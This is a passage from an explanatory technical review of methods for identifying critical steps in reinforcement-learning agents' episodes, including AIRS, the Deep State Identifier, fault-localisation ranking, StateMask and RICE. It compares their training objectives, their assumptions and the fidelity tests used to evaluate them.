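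Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on simulated driving, on disguising malware from a detector, and on selfish mining, in which a cryptocurrency miner hides new blocks in order to overwrite the public record later. They also used CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulation of an intruder moving through a computer network, with two network layouts. They replaced the agent's action at the top-ranked step, or its actions over a short run of steps in the longer tasks, with random ones, and compared the effect with that of doing the same at a randomly chosen point:

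relative reward difference = |change at the selected steps| / |change at random steps|

A score above 1 means the ranking beats a random choice. AIRS had the highest score in all five settings, ahead of attention, three gradient methods and two rankings based on value functions. Its lead was small on one of the network layouts. In selfish mining and driving, Yu and colleagues also tried replacing more actions. With six steps replaced in selfish mining, or 30% of the episode in driving, every method scored below 1, perhaps because so many random actions ruin an episode wherever they fall.

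### Finding critical frames in video

Recordings often lack the agent's actions. For example, a video of a robot shows where it went but not the commands it received. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* introduces a method for this case, the Deep State Identifier, which uses only frames and returns.

It has two networks. A predictor G estimates the return from a sequence of frames s, and a detector D gives each frame a number between 0 and 1, called a mask value. (This mask hides frames from a predictor. The state masks described later replace an agent's actions.) Multiplying each frame by its mask value fades out those with low values. Three training terms shape the detector:

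- The predictor should still estimate the return correctly from the masked sequence, s × D(s).
- The sum of the mask values should be small, so that the detector doesn't keep every frame.
- The predictor should do badly on the opposite sequence, s × (1 − D(s)), so that no useful frames are left out.

The two networks train in alternation. Afterwards the detector works alone, and its mask values give the ranking.

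The main test was a grid world in which an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The researchers labelled the states they considered critical, mostly those just before the agent picked up the key or opened a door. The detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed states and false alarms, was 80.28%, compared with 68.98% when it was trained with only the first term. The mask values also reflected context, averaging about 81% next to a door that the agent opened with the key in hand and 67% next to one that it opened without the key. Ordinary states averaged around 50%, so the values are more useful for ranking states than as probabilities. Agreement with the human labels shows only that the detector picks the states that people expect to be critical.

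The detector can also learn habits of one agent that don't apply to another. In Pong, the researchers trained it on recordings of a single policy, then disturbed the actions of other policies in the 30 states it ranked highest. For agents trained from different random starting points, this lowered the win rate by about 31 points, less than the drop of about 63 points from disturbing 30 randomly chosen states. When the researchers trained the detector on recordings from several policies, disturbing the states it chose lowered the win rate by about 85 points.

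The researchers also used the detector to train a new agent on the submarine game Seaquest. The usual algorithm looks a fixed number of steps ahead when it updates its action values, but they made it look ahead to the most critical state within the next five steps. The average return was 4,147, compared with 1,987 for a fixed five steps and 3,250 when the number of steps was chosen at random. Much of the gain may therefore come from varying the number of steps, even without the detector.

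### Crediting the training data instead

"Trajectory attribution" can also mean identifying which episodes in the training data led an agent to choose a particular action. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) study this in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment.

Their method groups similar recordings into clusters and, for each cluster, trains a new agent on the data without it. To explain a decision, it finds the cluster whose removal changes the action most. If several clusters tie, it chooses the one whose removal changes the data least. Each experiment used eight to ten clusters and so required as many extra agents. For Seaquest and a simulated running robot, the researchers first cut the recordings into pieces of 30 and 25 steps respectively.

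This explains where a habit came from but doesn't identify which step decided an episode. The two subjects are easy to confuse because papers often discuss them together. *TREX* (2026), for example, describes HIGHLIGHTS and the method of Deshmukh and colleagues under one heading on trajectory-based explanation.

Retraining has one advantage over reading a predictor, which is that it tests cause directly by removing data and observing what changes. But the result applies to a whole cluster, which *Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes can be hard to interpret. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) point out that one long recording may contain several behaviours, so they credit decisions to shorter segments instead.

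Deshmukh and colleagues also asked people to explain an agent's decisions on a simple navigation task, and reported that people misjudged what had influenced a decision 30% of the time. In the reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) partly confirmed three of the original paper's claims but could not support the one based on human participants.

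### Prediction is not causation

Even a perfectly accurate predictor, interpreted without error, would show only which steps carry information about the result. In Pong, the clearest sign of a lost point is a ball that has passed the paddle, and by then no action can help. EDGE highlighted the last few steps of a lost Pong game, when the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was caught out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier, and changing the agent's actions only at the highlighted steps might not prevent the loss.

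The training terms of the Deep State Identifier could reward the same error. Selecting a single frame that shows the final score would let the predictor estimate the return, would keep the sum of the mask values small, and might leave little useful information in the other frames. In another experiment, the researchers trained the method to tell two policies apart, one of which always entered the wrong room after picking up the key. The detector gave its highest values to frames inside that room, which identify the policy very well but come after the agent's bad decision to enter.

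Luck can also make a predictor mark a state as critical when it isn't. Suppose an agent wins 90% of the games in which it starts on the left and 10% of the others, whatever it does. The first frame predicts the result well, but no action taken there affects it. In situation A, the predictor makes the opposite error and misses a critical state, because the fatal action never appears in the recordings.

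Guo and colleagues found direct evidence of this gap. In one test, they kept only the highest-ranked steps and checked whether the predictor could still predict the result. In another, they replaced the agent's actions at the selected steps and let the game continue. Some rankings did well on the first test but poorly on the second, which means that they described the predictor much better than the agent. Yu and colleagues saw something similar in selfish mining. When their filter kept only the few steps with the strongest correlations, the ranking did worse than a random choice.

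Predictors can give better evidence about causes if the recordings contain different actions taken in the same state, ideally at random. Comparing the returns that follow then gives an estimate of the action values. Recordings of a well-trained agent offer few such comparisons, and methods such as AIRS and the Deep State Identifier use only the states, not the actions.

Even where the agent's action matters, an importance score doesn't measure whether the action was good or bad. Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS selected most often in selfish mining and made the agent take a random different action in one state at a time. The average reward fell for three of the states and rose for the other two. Changing the action in both of those two states raised it by 0.301.

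A ranking from a predictor can still save work by suggesting where to experiment. In one CyberBattleSim episode, the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled and never took over the network. AIRS ranked a step in the middle of the episode highest. Yu and colleagues replayed the episode up to that step, replaced one action with a random one and let the agent continue, and it captured the whole network. One replay can succeed by luck, but this one led them to examine the reward function, where they found two faults: actions carried no time penalty, and the agent earned rewards for attacks between machines it already owned. Microsoft acknowledged both reports. Agents trained with the faults corrected succeeded in 99.7% of runs on one network layout, up from 89.3%, and in 92.5% on the other, up from 80.5%.

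## Replacing actions and learning a state mask

The CyberBattleSim replay, in which changing one action let the agent capture the whole network, tested only one step of one episode. To rank all the states of a task this way, a researcher has to replace many actions over many runs and work out which replacements changed the result. One approach replaces actions at random and counts the failures that follow. Another trains a second neural network to choose which actions to replace.

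### Treating an agent like a faulty program

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjecture in *Ranking Policy Decisions* that only a few of an agent's decisions are better than a simple default action. To find those decisions, they borrow *spectrum-based fault localisation* from software testing. A tester runs a program on many inputs and records which lines of code ran each time and whether the output was correct. A line that runs more often in failed tests than in successful ones gets a high suspicion score, so the tester checks it first.

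With an agent, replacing an action is like planting a bug. The method works as follows:

1. The user defines success, for example as a return above some number X.
2. The agent plays an episode. When it first reaches a state, a weighted coin toss decides whether it will use its own action there or the default action, and the choice stands for the rest of the episode.
3. The method records whether the episode succeeded.
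4. After thousands of episodes, it scores each state by comparing the episodes that used the default action there with those that used the agent's own.

The chance of using the default was 20% in the Atari games and in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds, and 40% in CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. If the chance is too high, the agent nearly always fails, and if it's too low, few states get tested. Pouget and colleagues also adjusted X in most tasks to balance successes and failures. As a side effect, a decision that matters only for scores above X looks unimportant.

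For each state, let f_d and p_d be the numbers of failed and successful episodes that used the default action there, and f_π and p_π the same numbers for the agent's own action. Three of the four scoring formulas are then:

Ochiai = f_d / √((f_d + f_π)(f_d + p_d))

Tarantula = F / (F + P), where F = f_d / (f_d + f_π) and P = p_d / (p_d + p_π)

Wong-II = f_d − p_d

The fourth, Zoltar, resembles Ochiai but heavily penalises a state where the agent often fails with its own action and succeeds with the default. (The paper's definitions put the agent's own action where these formulas have the default. Taken literally, that would give the most important states the lowest scores.)

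Suppose 1,000 episodes pass through two states, X and Y, and half of the episodes fail.

| State | Default, failed | Default, succeeded | Own action, failed | Own action, succeeded | Ochiai | Tarantula | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 160 | 40 | 340 | 460 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 120 |
| Y | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |

The agent fails 80% of the time after a default action in X, compared with 42.5% after its own action. In Y, the default action makes no difference. All three formulas rank X first.

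The coin toss makes this a randomised experiment, because nothing about the episode so far influences whether the agent uses the default action. With a return predictor, by contrast, a sign of defeat can look like its cause. However, the agent also uses the default action in about a fifth of the other states it visits, or two fifths in CartPole. The scores therefore describe a weaker agent than the user's, and a state may look critical because that weaker agent can't recover from a mistake there.

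The method can score only visited states, and an Atari screen rarely repeats exactly. Pouget and colleagues therefore shrank each screen to 18 by 14 pixels with nine levels of brightness, and counted screens that became identical as a single state. In Boxing, about 75% of the states that the agent met afterwards still had no score.

### How many decisions matter?

To check a ranking, Pouget and colleagues built *pruned policies*, which use the agent's own action in the highest-ranked states and a default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, a pruned policy should do well while using the agent's own action in few states. In Pong, with "repeat the previous action" as the default, a pruned policy recovered 90% of the agent's performance by using the agent's own action in 21% of the states.

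Those states came up often, though, and accounted for 42% of the time steps. In other games, the gap between the share of states and the share of steps was much larger. Pruned policies reached 90% of the original performance in 17 of 23 Atari games, but in 13 of those 17 the agent still used its own action in at least 84% of the steps. In StarGunner, it needed its own action in 40% of the states, which made up 99% of the steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many of the states an agent might meet are unimportant, but much weaker evidence that most of its moves are. The figures are also somewhat inflated because they use whichever of the four formulas did best at each point.

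The default action also affects how many of an agent's decisions appear to matter, just as the choice of default policy changed the lazy gap in the river-crossing example. When Pouget and colleagues used random actions as the default in Pong, instead of repeating the previous action, the agent needed its own action in 96% of the steps rather than 42%. This is probably because repeating an action often leaves the paddle in a reasonable place, while random moves shake it out of position. Pouget and colleagues say, however, that the choice of default doesn't affect their conclusions.

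They also compared a good CartPole agent with one whose training they had stopped early. The two agreed on 64% of actions overall, but on 80% in the tenth of states ranked most important for the good agent. The weaker agent had apparently learned the most important decisions first, and most of the disagreements were in lower-ranked states. If this holds in other tasks, a developer can't assume that a weak agent's mistakes are in the states that matter most for a strong one.

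A suspicion score has no natural unit. In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) replace it with how much the expected return falls when the agent takes a random action in a state instead of its own. For an agent that always takes the best action, this is the lazy gap with a random default, but estimated by running the agent rather than reading its action values. In twenty grid worlds with lava to avoid, policies pruned using this score did about as well as those pruned using fault localisation, but the score is easier to interpret because it is an amount of return lost. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) rank clusters of states by a covariance estimate, and argue that this describes the importance of decisions more accurately than scoring states individually.

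### A network that chooses which actions to replace

All of these methods keep a list of scores, so they can't score a state that isn't on the list. StateMask instead trains a neural network, called a *state mask*, that can score any state, including one it hasn't seen. The agent under study, called the *target agent*, stays unchanged.

At each step the target agent picks an action aₜ as usual. The mask looks at the same state and picks a number mₜ, which is 0 or 1:

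- If mₜ = 0, the environment receives the target agent's action aₜ.
- If mₜ = 1, the environment receives a random action other than aₜ.

The target agent and its mask together form the *masked agent*. The mask gives a probability for each choice, and Cheng and colleagues use the probability of keeping the target agent's action as a measure of the state's importance.

This turns the search for critical states into an ordinary reinforcement learning task. The target agent never changes, so it counts as part of the mask's environment. The mask is an agent with only two actions, "keep" and "replace", however many the target agent has. This also avoids the difficulty that value-gap methods have with continuous actions. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another, the target agent's action is a list of 17 numbers, and the method only needs to draw one such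 list at random. For tasks with several agents, Cheng and colleagues train a separate mask for each one and hold the others fixed.

The aim is to replace as many actions as possible without changing the result. Writing η for the expected return, the main objective is to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(target agent)|

Two difficulties follow. The absolute value makes training unstable, and a mask that never replaces anything satisfies the objective perfectly.

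### Why the return overshoots

An obvious way to handle the absolute value can leave the masked agent's return swinging around the target agent's without settling. This method compares the two returns at every update, then trains the mask to raise the masked agent's return if it is lower than the target agent's and to lower it if it is higher. The return may not settle because neither kind of update aims to match the target agent's return. For example, if the target agent's return is 10 and the masked agent's is 9.5, one update might raise the masked agent's return to 11 and the next might lower it to 9.

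Cheng and colleagues first work out how far an update may safely go. If the old masked return is no higher than the new one, the new one is at least as close to the target agent's return whenever

η(old) ≤ η(new) ≤ 2η(target) − η(old)

The upper limit is as far above the target agent's return as the masked agent's old return was below it. If the target agent's return is 10 and the masked agent's was 8 before the update, any new return from 8 to 12 is at least as close to 10 as the old one.

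The return of a new mask isn't known until the masked agent has played with it, so the method needs an estimate from data it already has. It takes one from *trust region policy optimisation*, an earlier training algorithm:

L(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₘ p_new(m|s) A_old(s,m)

Here ρ(s) measures how often the old masked agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. p_new(m|s) is the probability that the new mask makes choice m there. A_old(s,m) is the *advantage* of that choice, meaning how much more return it brings than the old mask's average choice in the same state. The estimate assumes that the new masked agent will visit the same states as the old one, which is nearly true if the two masks are similar. The error is at most a constant C times the largest difference between the masks in any state:

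|η(new) − L(new)| ≤ C × KL_max

KL again measures how much two probability distributions differ. The masked return is certain to move closer to the target if L(new) − C × KL_max is at least η(old) and L(new) + C × KL_max is at most 2η(target) − η(old). An update that stays within a small *trust region* around the old mask can meet both conditions.

This gives the problem that StateMask sets out to solve at each update: maximise L(new), subject to three limits.

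- L(new) must stay below 2η(target) − η(old), with a small margin δ.
- The new mask must differ from the old one by no more than δ on average.
- The mask must replace at least a share c of the actions.

The last limit is the *sparsity* constraint, which rules out the mask that never replaces anything.

The proof of the guarantee covers only a masked agent whose return is no higher than the target agent's. If its return is higher, say 12 against 10, the inequality requires a new return of at least 12 and at most 8, which is impossible. The practical algorithm also limits the average difference between the masks, not the largest one, so the error bound no longer strictly applies. Even so, in all ten games that Cheng and colleagues tested, the gap between the two returns shrank during training and then levelled off.

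### The training loop

The limit on the return is still awkward to enforce directly. Cheng and colleagues use a standard technique, a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

L(new) − λ[L(new) − 2η(target) + η(old) + δ]

Leaving out the terms that don't depend on the new mask, this is (1 − λ)L(new). When λ is below 1, maximising it raises the return, and when λ is above 1, maximising it lowers the return. Training alternates between updating the mask and updating the multiplier, which is called a primal-dual method:

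1. Run the target agent alone 500 times to estimate η(target), and set λ to 0.
2. Run the masked agent, recording the states, the mask's choices and the rewards.
3. Estimate the advantage of each choice, using a second network that predicts state values.
4. Update the mask to raise the return if λ is below 1, or to lower it if λ is above 1. At the same time, reward it for replacing actions, with a weight w.
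5. Lower λ if L(new) is under its limit, or raise λ if it is over. λ can never fall below 0.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 4 uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that removes the incentive to change the probability of any choice by more than about 20% in one update. The loop switches between raising and lowering the return, as the naive method does, but λ changes gradually, so a single overshoot doesn't necessarily reverse the direction of training.

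Step 4 uses the weight w in place of the minimum share c. Cheng and colleagues set w to zero in five of their ten games, including StarCraft II and You-Shall-Not-Pass, so nothing in the objective for those games discouraged the mask from keeping every action. The masks may still have been useful because a new mask keeps and replaces actions about equally often. Training then pushes it towards "keep" where replacing the action lowers the return a lot, and hardly changes it where replacing the action doesn't lower the return. If so, the ranking in those games depends on where training started and when it stopped, as well as on the objective.

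The number of training steps ranged from 800 in CartPole to 80 million in StarCraft II. All the training happens in a simulator, which doesn't have to save and restore states because every run can start from the beginning. The trained mask can then score the steps of a recorded episode without further simulation. Those scores reflect what random actions do in the simulator, so if a simulated car grips the road better than a real one, the mask may label a dangerous bend as unimportant.

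### Dropping the absolute value

Much of this machinery exists because the masked agent might do better than the target agent. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, a method for retraining agents from their critical states, remove it by assuming that this can't happen. In every state, they assume, a random action is on average no better than the target agent's own choice:

E_random[A(s,a)] ≤ 0 for every state s

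A(s,a) is now the advantage of the target agent's actions, Q(s,a) − V(s). A standard result, the performance difference lemma, gives the gap between two policies as a sum of advantages along the path that one of them takes. For the masked agent, this is

η(masked) − η(target) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_s E_a[A(s,a)]

where s ranges over the states that the masked agent visits and a over the actions it takes there. With some probability the mask keeps the target agent's action. Those cases add nothing, because the average advantage of a policy's own choices is zero by definition. What remains is the probability of replacement, r(s), times the average advantage of a random action:

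η(masked) − η(target) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_s[r(s) × E_random[A(s,a)]]

If the assumption holds, no term on the right is positive, so the masked agent's return cannot exceed the target agent's. Minimizing the gap between the two returns is then the same as maximizing the masked agent's return, which requires no absolute value, mirror-image limit or multiplier.

The mask that never replaces anything would still be the best answer, so RICE pays a bonus α for every replaced action:

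new reward = ordinary reward + α × mₜ

Ordinary PPO can train the mask on this reward without comparing the masked agent's return with the target agent's at every update. Cheng and colleagues report that this cut training time by an average of 16.8% for the same number of samples. Over eight tasks, the reduction ranged from about 12% in selfish mining to 19% in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For the driving agent, training took about 25 hours instead of 30. They found the rankings about as faithful as StateMask's.

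A RICE mask works much like a lazy-MDP agent, except that it receives a bonus α each time it replaces the target agent's action with a random one, whereas a lazy-MDP agent receives a penalty each time it chooses to act. The two incentives are equivalent if every episode has the same length. Unlike lazy-MDP training, RICE keeps the target agent fixed, so the mask explains an existing agent.

### What the bonus does in the three situations

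In situations A, B and C from the earlier table, the agent always takes a best action, and the mask replaces it with one of the other three at random. In A the agent's action is worth 10 and the others are worth 10, 10 and 0, an average of 6.67, so replacing it loses 3.33 on average. In B the average loss is 8 − 2 = 6, and in C it is zero. These losses are 4/3 times the lazy gaps because the mask always picks a different action, whereas a lazy agent's random choice is sometimes the agent's own action.

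If each situation is a separate task with one decision, the mask should replace the action whenever α is greater than the cost.

| Situation | Cost of replacing | Net gain with α = 1 | Net gain with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.33 | −2.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 6 | −5 | −2 |
| C | 0 | +1 | +4 |

The mask replaces the agent's action wherever that action is worth less than the bonus α. With α = 1, it replaces the action only in C. With α = 4, it does so in A and C, and with α above 6, in all three.

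In a longer task, α is only roughly a threshold, because replacing an action also changes which states come next, and therefore how many bonuses remain to collect. The mask might learn to keep a Pac-Man agent alive only because survival brings more bonuses of α, or to take a small loss now to reach a place where random moves are harmless.

The size of α relative to the rewards also matters. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the target agent scored about 2,024, or two points per step. RICE's list of settings gives α as 0.0001, although the accompanying text says 0.01. At 0.0001, a mask that replaced every action would collect a total bonus of 0.1. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, replacing an action would therefore increase the mask's total reward only if that action contributed almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues tried values of 0.01,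 0.001 and 0.0001 and found little difference in the quality of the rankings. This robustness is reassuring, but it is odd if α determines which states count as critical.

### Are the grades meaningful?

Both methods rank the steps of an episode by the mask's probability of keeping the action, so a step with a probability of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.6. But a perfectly trained RICE mask won't necessarily produce intermediate probabilities like these.

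Adding the bonus to the earlier equation shows why. Apart from a constant, the mask maximises

1/(1 − γ) × E_s[r(s) × (α − cost(s))]

where cost(s) is the average loss from a random action in state s. In a single situation, the total changes in a straight line as r(s) goes from 0 to 1. The best value is therefore at one end or the other, unless the cost happens to equal α exactly. The same is true of longer tasks. Choosing between "keep" and "replace" is itself a Markov decision process, and every such process with finitely many states has a best policy that always makes the same choice in the same state.

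An ideal mask divides states into two groups but does not rank the states within each group. With α = 1, it keeps the action in both A and B with probability 1, although replacing the action reduces the reward nearly twice as much in B. With α = 4, it gives both A and C a score of 0, although replacing the action does harm in A but not in C.

Real masks do give intermediate probabilities, presumably because training hasn't finished, and these may still be informative. If a mask starts at 0.5 everywhere and α is 1, simple gradient training raises the probability of keeping the action at a rate proportional to 5 in B and 2.33 in A, and lowers it in C. If training stops early, the mask ranks B first, then A, then C, which is the right order. However, the rate of change is also proportional to how often the agent visits the state, so a common state of modest importance can rank above a rare one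 that decides the game. PPO also limits how far each probability moves in one update, which can make A and B rise at about the same rate.

Cheng and colleagues offer a stronger interpretation in RICE's appendix. They state that the mask approximates the difference between the value of the agent's action and the average value of all actions, and that this difference is proportional to the action value. They give no proof of the first claim, and an all-or-nothing mask contradicts it. The three situations contradict the second claim, because C has the highest action value, 12, but a difference of zero.

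StateMask's sparsity constraint can produce intermediate importance scores even in a perfect mask, but these scores don't measure how important a state is. Suppose A, B and C occur equally often and the mask must replace at least half of all actions. The mask affects the agent's performance least if it replaces every action in C, half of those in A and none in B, so A gets a score of 0.5. If the required share were 40%, A's score would be 0.8, and at 60% it would be 0.2, even though A itself hasn't changed.

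Training several masks with different values of α and noting the value at which each state changes from "keep" to "replace" could give a more dependable ranking. In the example, masks with α = 1 and α = 4 are enough to rank B above A and A above C. Each value requires a full training run. Another option is to train one mask and measure how much the mask's expected return differs between keeping and replacing the action in each state. This gives a graded score in units of reward.

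### When random actions beat the agent

RICE's assumption holds for an agent that always takes the best available action, since the best action can't be worse than the average. It may not hold for an agent that makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues defend it by arguing that a trained policy performs much better than a random one. That is true of overall performance, but the assumption has to hold in every state, and a good agent may still choose a worse-than-average action in some of them.

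Suppose the agent in situation A has learned the fatal action, which earns 0. The other three actions each earn 10, so a random replacement gains 10 on average. A RICE mask will always replace the action, because doing so earns both the extra return and the bonus. The state then has an importance of 0, although it is the one a developer needs to find. Even a few exceptions like this can matter a great deal, because a mask that maximises the return will learn to replace the action in those states.

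An experiment in StateMask's supplement tests this problem. Cheng and colleagues trained an alternative mask, PPOMask, which maximises the masked return and keeps the sparsity term, much like the mask RICE adopted a year later. They tested it on poorly trained agents in four games, taking three agents from halfway through training and the weakest of three penalty kickers for the fourth. In every game, PPOMask's return was further from the target agent's than StateMask's was. The largest gap was in Breakthrough, a board game in which players race their pieces to the far side, where PPOMask's return differed from the target agent's by 29% and StateMask's by 13%. Cheng and colleagues explain that PPOMask produced a masked agent that played better than the original, which RICE's theorem rules out. PPOMask's rankings were also less faithful. They suggest that it randomised the agent's mistakes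 because this helped the agent win, and so marked them as unimportant.

RICE's rankings were later found to match StateMask's, but on different tasks and agents, so this result doesn't settle the matter. RICE is meant for agents that have stopped improving before reaching their best, and some of these may be close to optimal in most states while others make frequent blunders. A user can partly check which kind they have by comparing the masked agent's return with the original's. If the masked agent does clearly better, the assumption is false for the original agent. If it does worse, the original agent may still make a few mistakes, because the harm from replacing its many good actions can outweigh the gain from replacing its few bad ones.

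### Steps that hide each other

StateMask doesn't need RICE's assumption, but it can miss mistakes in another way. Suppose the agent makes a good move at step 20 and a bad one at step 60, so that replacing the first loses 5 points and replacing the second gains 5. If the mask replaces both, the return doesn't change and the sparsity term rewards the replacements, so the two most important steps of the episode look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that helpful and harmful steps can offset each other like this, and leave the problem to future work. A RICE mask would keep the good move at step 20, but still replace the bad one at step 60 and mark it as unimportant.

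The offsetting steps can be in different episodes. StateMask compares average returns, so a masked agent that loses half of the games the original won, but wins an equal number that the original lost, would have the same average return as the original.

Backup chances can hide important states even if every move is good. Suppose a goalkeeper robot has two chances to stop a shot and needs only one. Replacing its action at either moment alone doesn't change the result, but replacing both loses the game. A method that tests one state at a time would score both moments as unimportant. A learned mask would keep the action at one moment and replace the other, and the choice could depend on the random starting point of its training. Pouget and colleagues' method is partly protected against this because it replaces actions in many states at once, so in some episodes it will replace both. McNamee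 and Chockler suggest that more elaborate causal methods could look for combinations of decisions directly, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. An episode of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps and about 1.3 million groups of three.

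## Testing whether a ranking is right

Nobody has a list of the truly critical steps in a long episode, so a ranking can't be checked against one. Human labels, like those for the key-and-door grid world, only record which steps people expect to be critical. Researchers instead take the steps that a method ranks highest, make the agent act at random there, and measure how much the return changes. They call the result *fidelity*. This is a sensible measure, but the details of the test matter a lot, and some of them favour particular methods.

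### The fidelity test

Guo and colleagues designed the test for EDGE. They rejected the simplest idea, which is to change some actions inside a recorded episode. A different move at step 60 leads to different states from step 61 onwards, so the rest of the recording no longer describes a game that could have happened. The agent has to play on from the change. For each recorded episode, the test therefore goes as follows:

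1. Take the K highest-ranked steps.
2. Find the longest unbroken run among them, and call its length l.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
4. Take random actions for l steps.
5. Let the agent finish the episode with its own policy.
6. Compare the new return with the recorded one, and call the absolute difference d.

If the policy is a recurrent network, it still receives the states during the random run, so its memory has no gap when it takes over again.

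The fidelity score combines the size of the change with the length of the run:

fidelity = log(d/dmax) − log(l/L)

L is the length of the episode and dmax is the largest possible change in return. In EDGE, a low score was good. Cheng and colleagues flipped the sign for StateMask so that a high score is good, and RICE kept their version.

The score is the logarithm of a ratio, namely the share of the maximum change divided by the share of the episode. With natural logarithms, some cases come out like this:

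| Run's share of the episode | Share of the maximum change | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 40% | 100% | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The first run scores higher than the second, even though the second caused twice the change, because the score favors change concentrated in a short run. That suits a developer hunting for one mistake, but not someone who wants to find everything that mattered. Longer runs also have a lower maximum score. A run that covers 40% of the episode can't score above 0.92, so a fall in a method's score as K rises doesn't mean that its ranking gets worse further down.

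### One run per episode

The test leaves most of the ranking unchecked. Suppose a method's top 20 steps in a 200-step game consist of 18 isolated steps, one of which decides the game, and two neighbouring steps that hardly matter. The test randomises only the two neighbours, so it misses the decisive step. Guo and colleagues concede that the test could be improved by covering several runs, and say they will look for more rigorous tests and metrics.

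The length of the run also differs between methods, so part of the score reflects how smooth a ranking is rather than how accurate it is. The top steps tend to form one long run if importance changes smoothly from step to step, and only short runs if it changes abruptly. If 20 of an episode's 200 steps are picked at random, the longest run is usually two steps, or 1% of the episode. Those two steps need to cause only a tenth of the maximum change to score 2.30, while a single run of all 20 steps would have to cause the maximum change to get the same score. A short run isn't always an advantage, though. In Beamrider, a single random action usually did little harm, so a short run may score badly even for its length.

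In RICE's version, Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by sliding a fixed-width window along the episode and randomising the actions in the window with the highest average importance. Every method then gets a run of the same length, so only the change in return separates their scores. The test can still miss an isolated critical step. If one step has an importance of 1 and its neighbours have 0, a ten-step window around it averages 0.1, so a window of ten steps at 0.2 each would be selected instead.

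### What the comparisons found

In its own tests, EDGE had the best fidelity at every K on Pong and two simulated-robot games. The other methods were RUDDER, the saliency methods, a network with attention, and a "rationale" network that selects part of its input before predicting. On CartPole and Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright and keeps it there, EDGE came first in most but not all settings. Guo and colleagues ran significance tests on their attack and repair results, with three runs per method, but not on the fidelity scores.

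EDGE's success is a little surprising, because its fixed weights make it pick the same stretch of time in every game, or at most one stretch for wins and another for losses. The competing methods could adapt to each game but did worse. Perhaps these games tend to be decided at about the same time, or perhaps the competing rankings were poor. Comparing EDGE with a simple fixed rule, such as always randomising the last tenth of the episode, would help to tell which.

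Cheng and colleagues evaluated StateMask much more broadly, on ten tasks ranging from CartPole to StarCraft II and the three-player card game DouDizhu. For each target agent they explained 500 episodes, with K set to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps, and repeated everything three times. StateMask had the highest score in every task at every K. They attribute its large advantage over EDGE in DouDizhu and StarCraft II to EDGE's trouble with long episodes. StateMask also scored highest on the four deliberately weaker agents described earlier. They present the scores only as charts, so the exact margins are hard to judge.

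The other two competitors, rankings by state value and by lazy gap, had disadvantages beyond those already described. Cheng and colleagues took the absolute value of each competitor's importance scores. In a game that gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the absolute state value is largest when the result is nearly certain. The agent's next action usually matters least at that point, so a ranking by absolute state value should do badly.

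For an agent that always takes the best action, the lazy gap measures the average loss from one random action. If the test randomised single steps, no method could beat a ranking by exact lazy gaps except by luck or through quirks in how the score is calculated. But the agents in at least four of the games couldn't supply action values, so Cheng and colleagues had to approximate them. The test also randomises runs of consecutive steps, and the harm from a run isn't the sum of the harm from randomising each step alone. StateMask therefore beat an approximate lazy gap on a somewhat different task, which is useful for choosing a tool but isn't evidence against the lazy gap as a definition.

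RICE's comparison included a random ranking as a baseline, which StateMask's did not. Cheng and colleagues tested eight tasks, four with simulated robots and four from applications: selfish mining, network defence, driving and malware. They again used 500 episodes and the same four values of K. RICE's masks and StateMask's scored about the same, and both beat randomly chosen steps in all eight tasks. This is stronger evidence than StateMask's earlier win on every test, because beating a random ranking shows that the masks hold information about where random actions do damage.

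It is still an easy standard to meet, and it is not an independent replication, because Xian Wu and Xinyu Xing are authors of the EDGE, StateMask and RICE papers.

Cheng and colleagues varied the weight on StateMask's sparsity term from 0 to 0.01 in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass. The masks replaced more actions at higher weights, but their fidelity hardly changed. They take this as a sign of robustness. It may also mean that a test of one run per episode can't distinguish masks that differ outside that run.

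### Checking the steps at the bottom

The fidelity test looks only at the top of a ranking. StateMask's other check looks at the bottom, by letting the mask randomise the steps it treats as unimportant and measuring the effect on the average return:

relative error = |η(target) − η(masked)| / |η(target)|

The error, measured over 500 games per task, averaged 5.17% across the ten tasks. It was 0.40% in StarCraft II, 11.02% in Breakthrough and highest in DouDizhu, at 14.98%. In Breakthrough and DouDizhu, the steps that the mask randomised mattered somewhat together.

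A low error means little by itself, because a mask that never replaces an action has an error of zero. The reader also needs to know the share of actions replaced, which Cheng and colleagues chart for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass. In CartPole, for example, the error was 0.00%, and both agents earned 99.34, the maximum for 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. CartPole has only two actions, so every replacement is the opposite of what the agent chose. Keeping the pole up would be impressive only if the mask had replaced many actions.

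Percentage errors can also mislead when average returns differ in size. DouDizhu's error is about 0.06 on an average return of 0.40, while Breakthrough's is about 0.11 on 0.98, so Breakthrough has the larger absolute error but the smaller percentage error.

### Training on the test

A state mask learns by trying random actions and observing the return, which is also how the fidelity test works. EDGE learns from recordings and never encounters this intervention, so comparing the two on this test favors the state mask.

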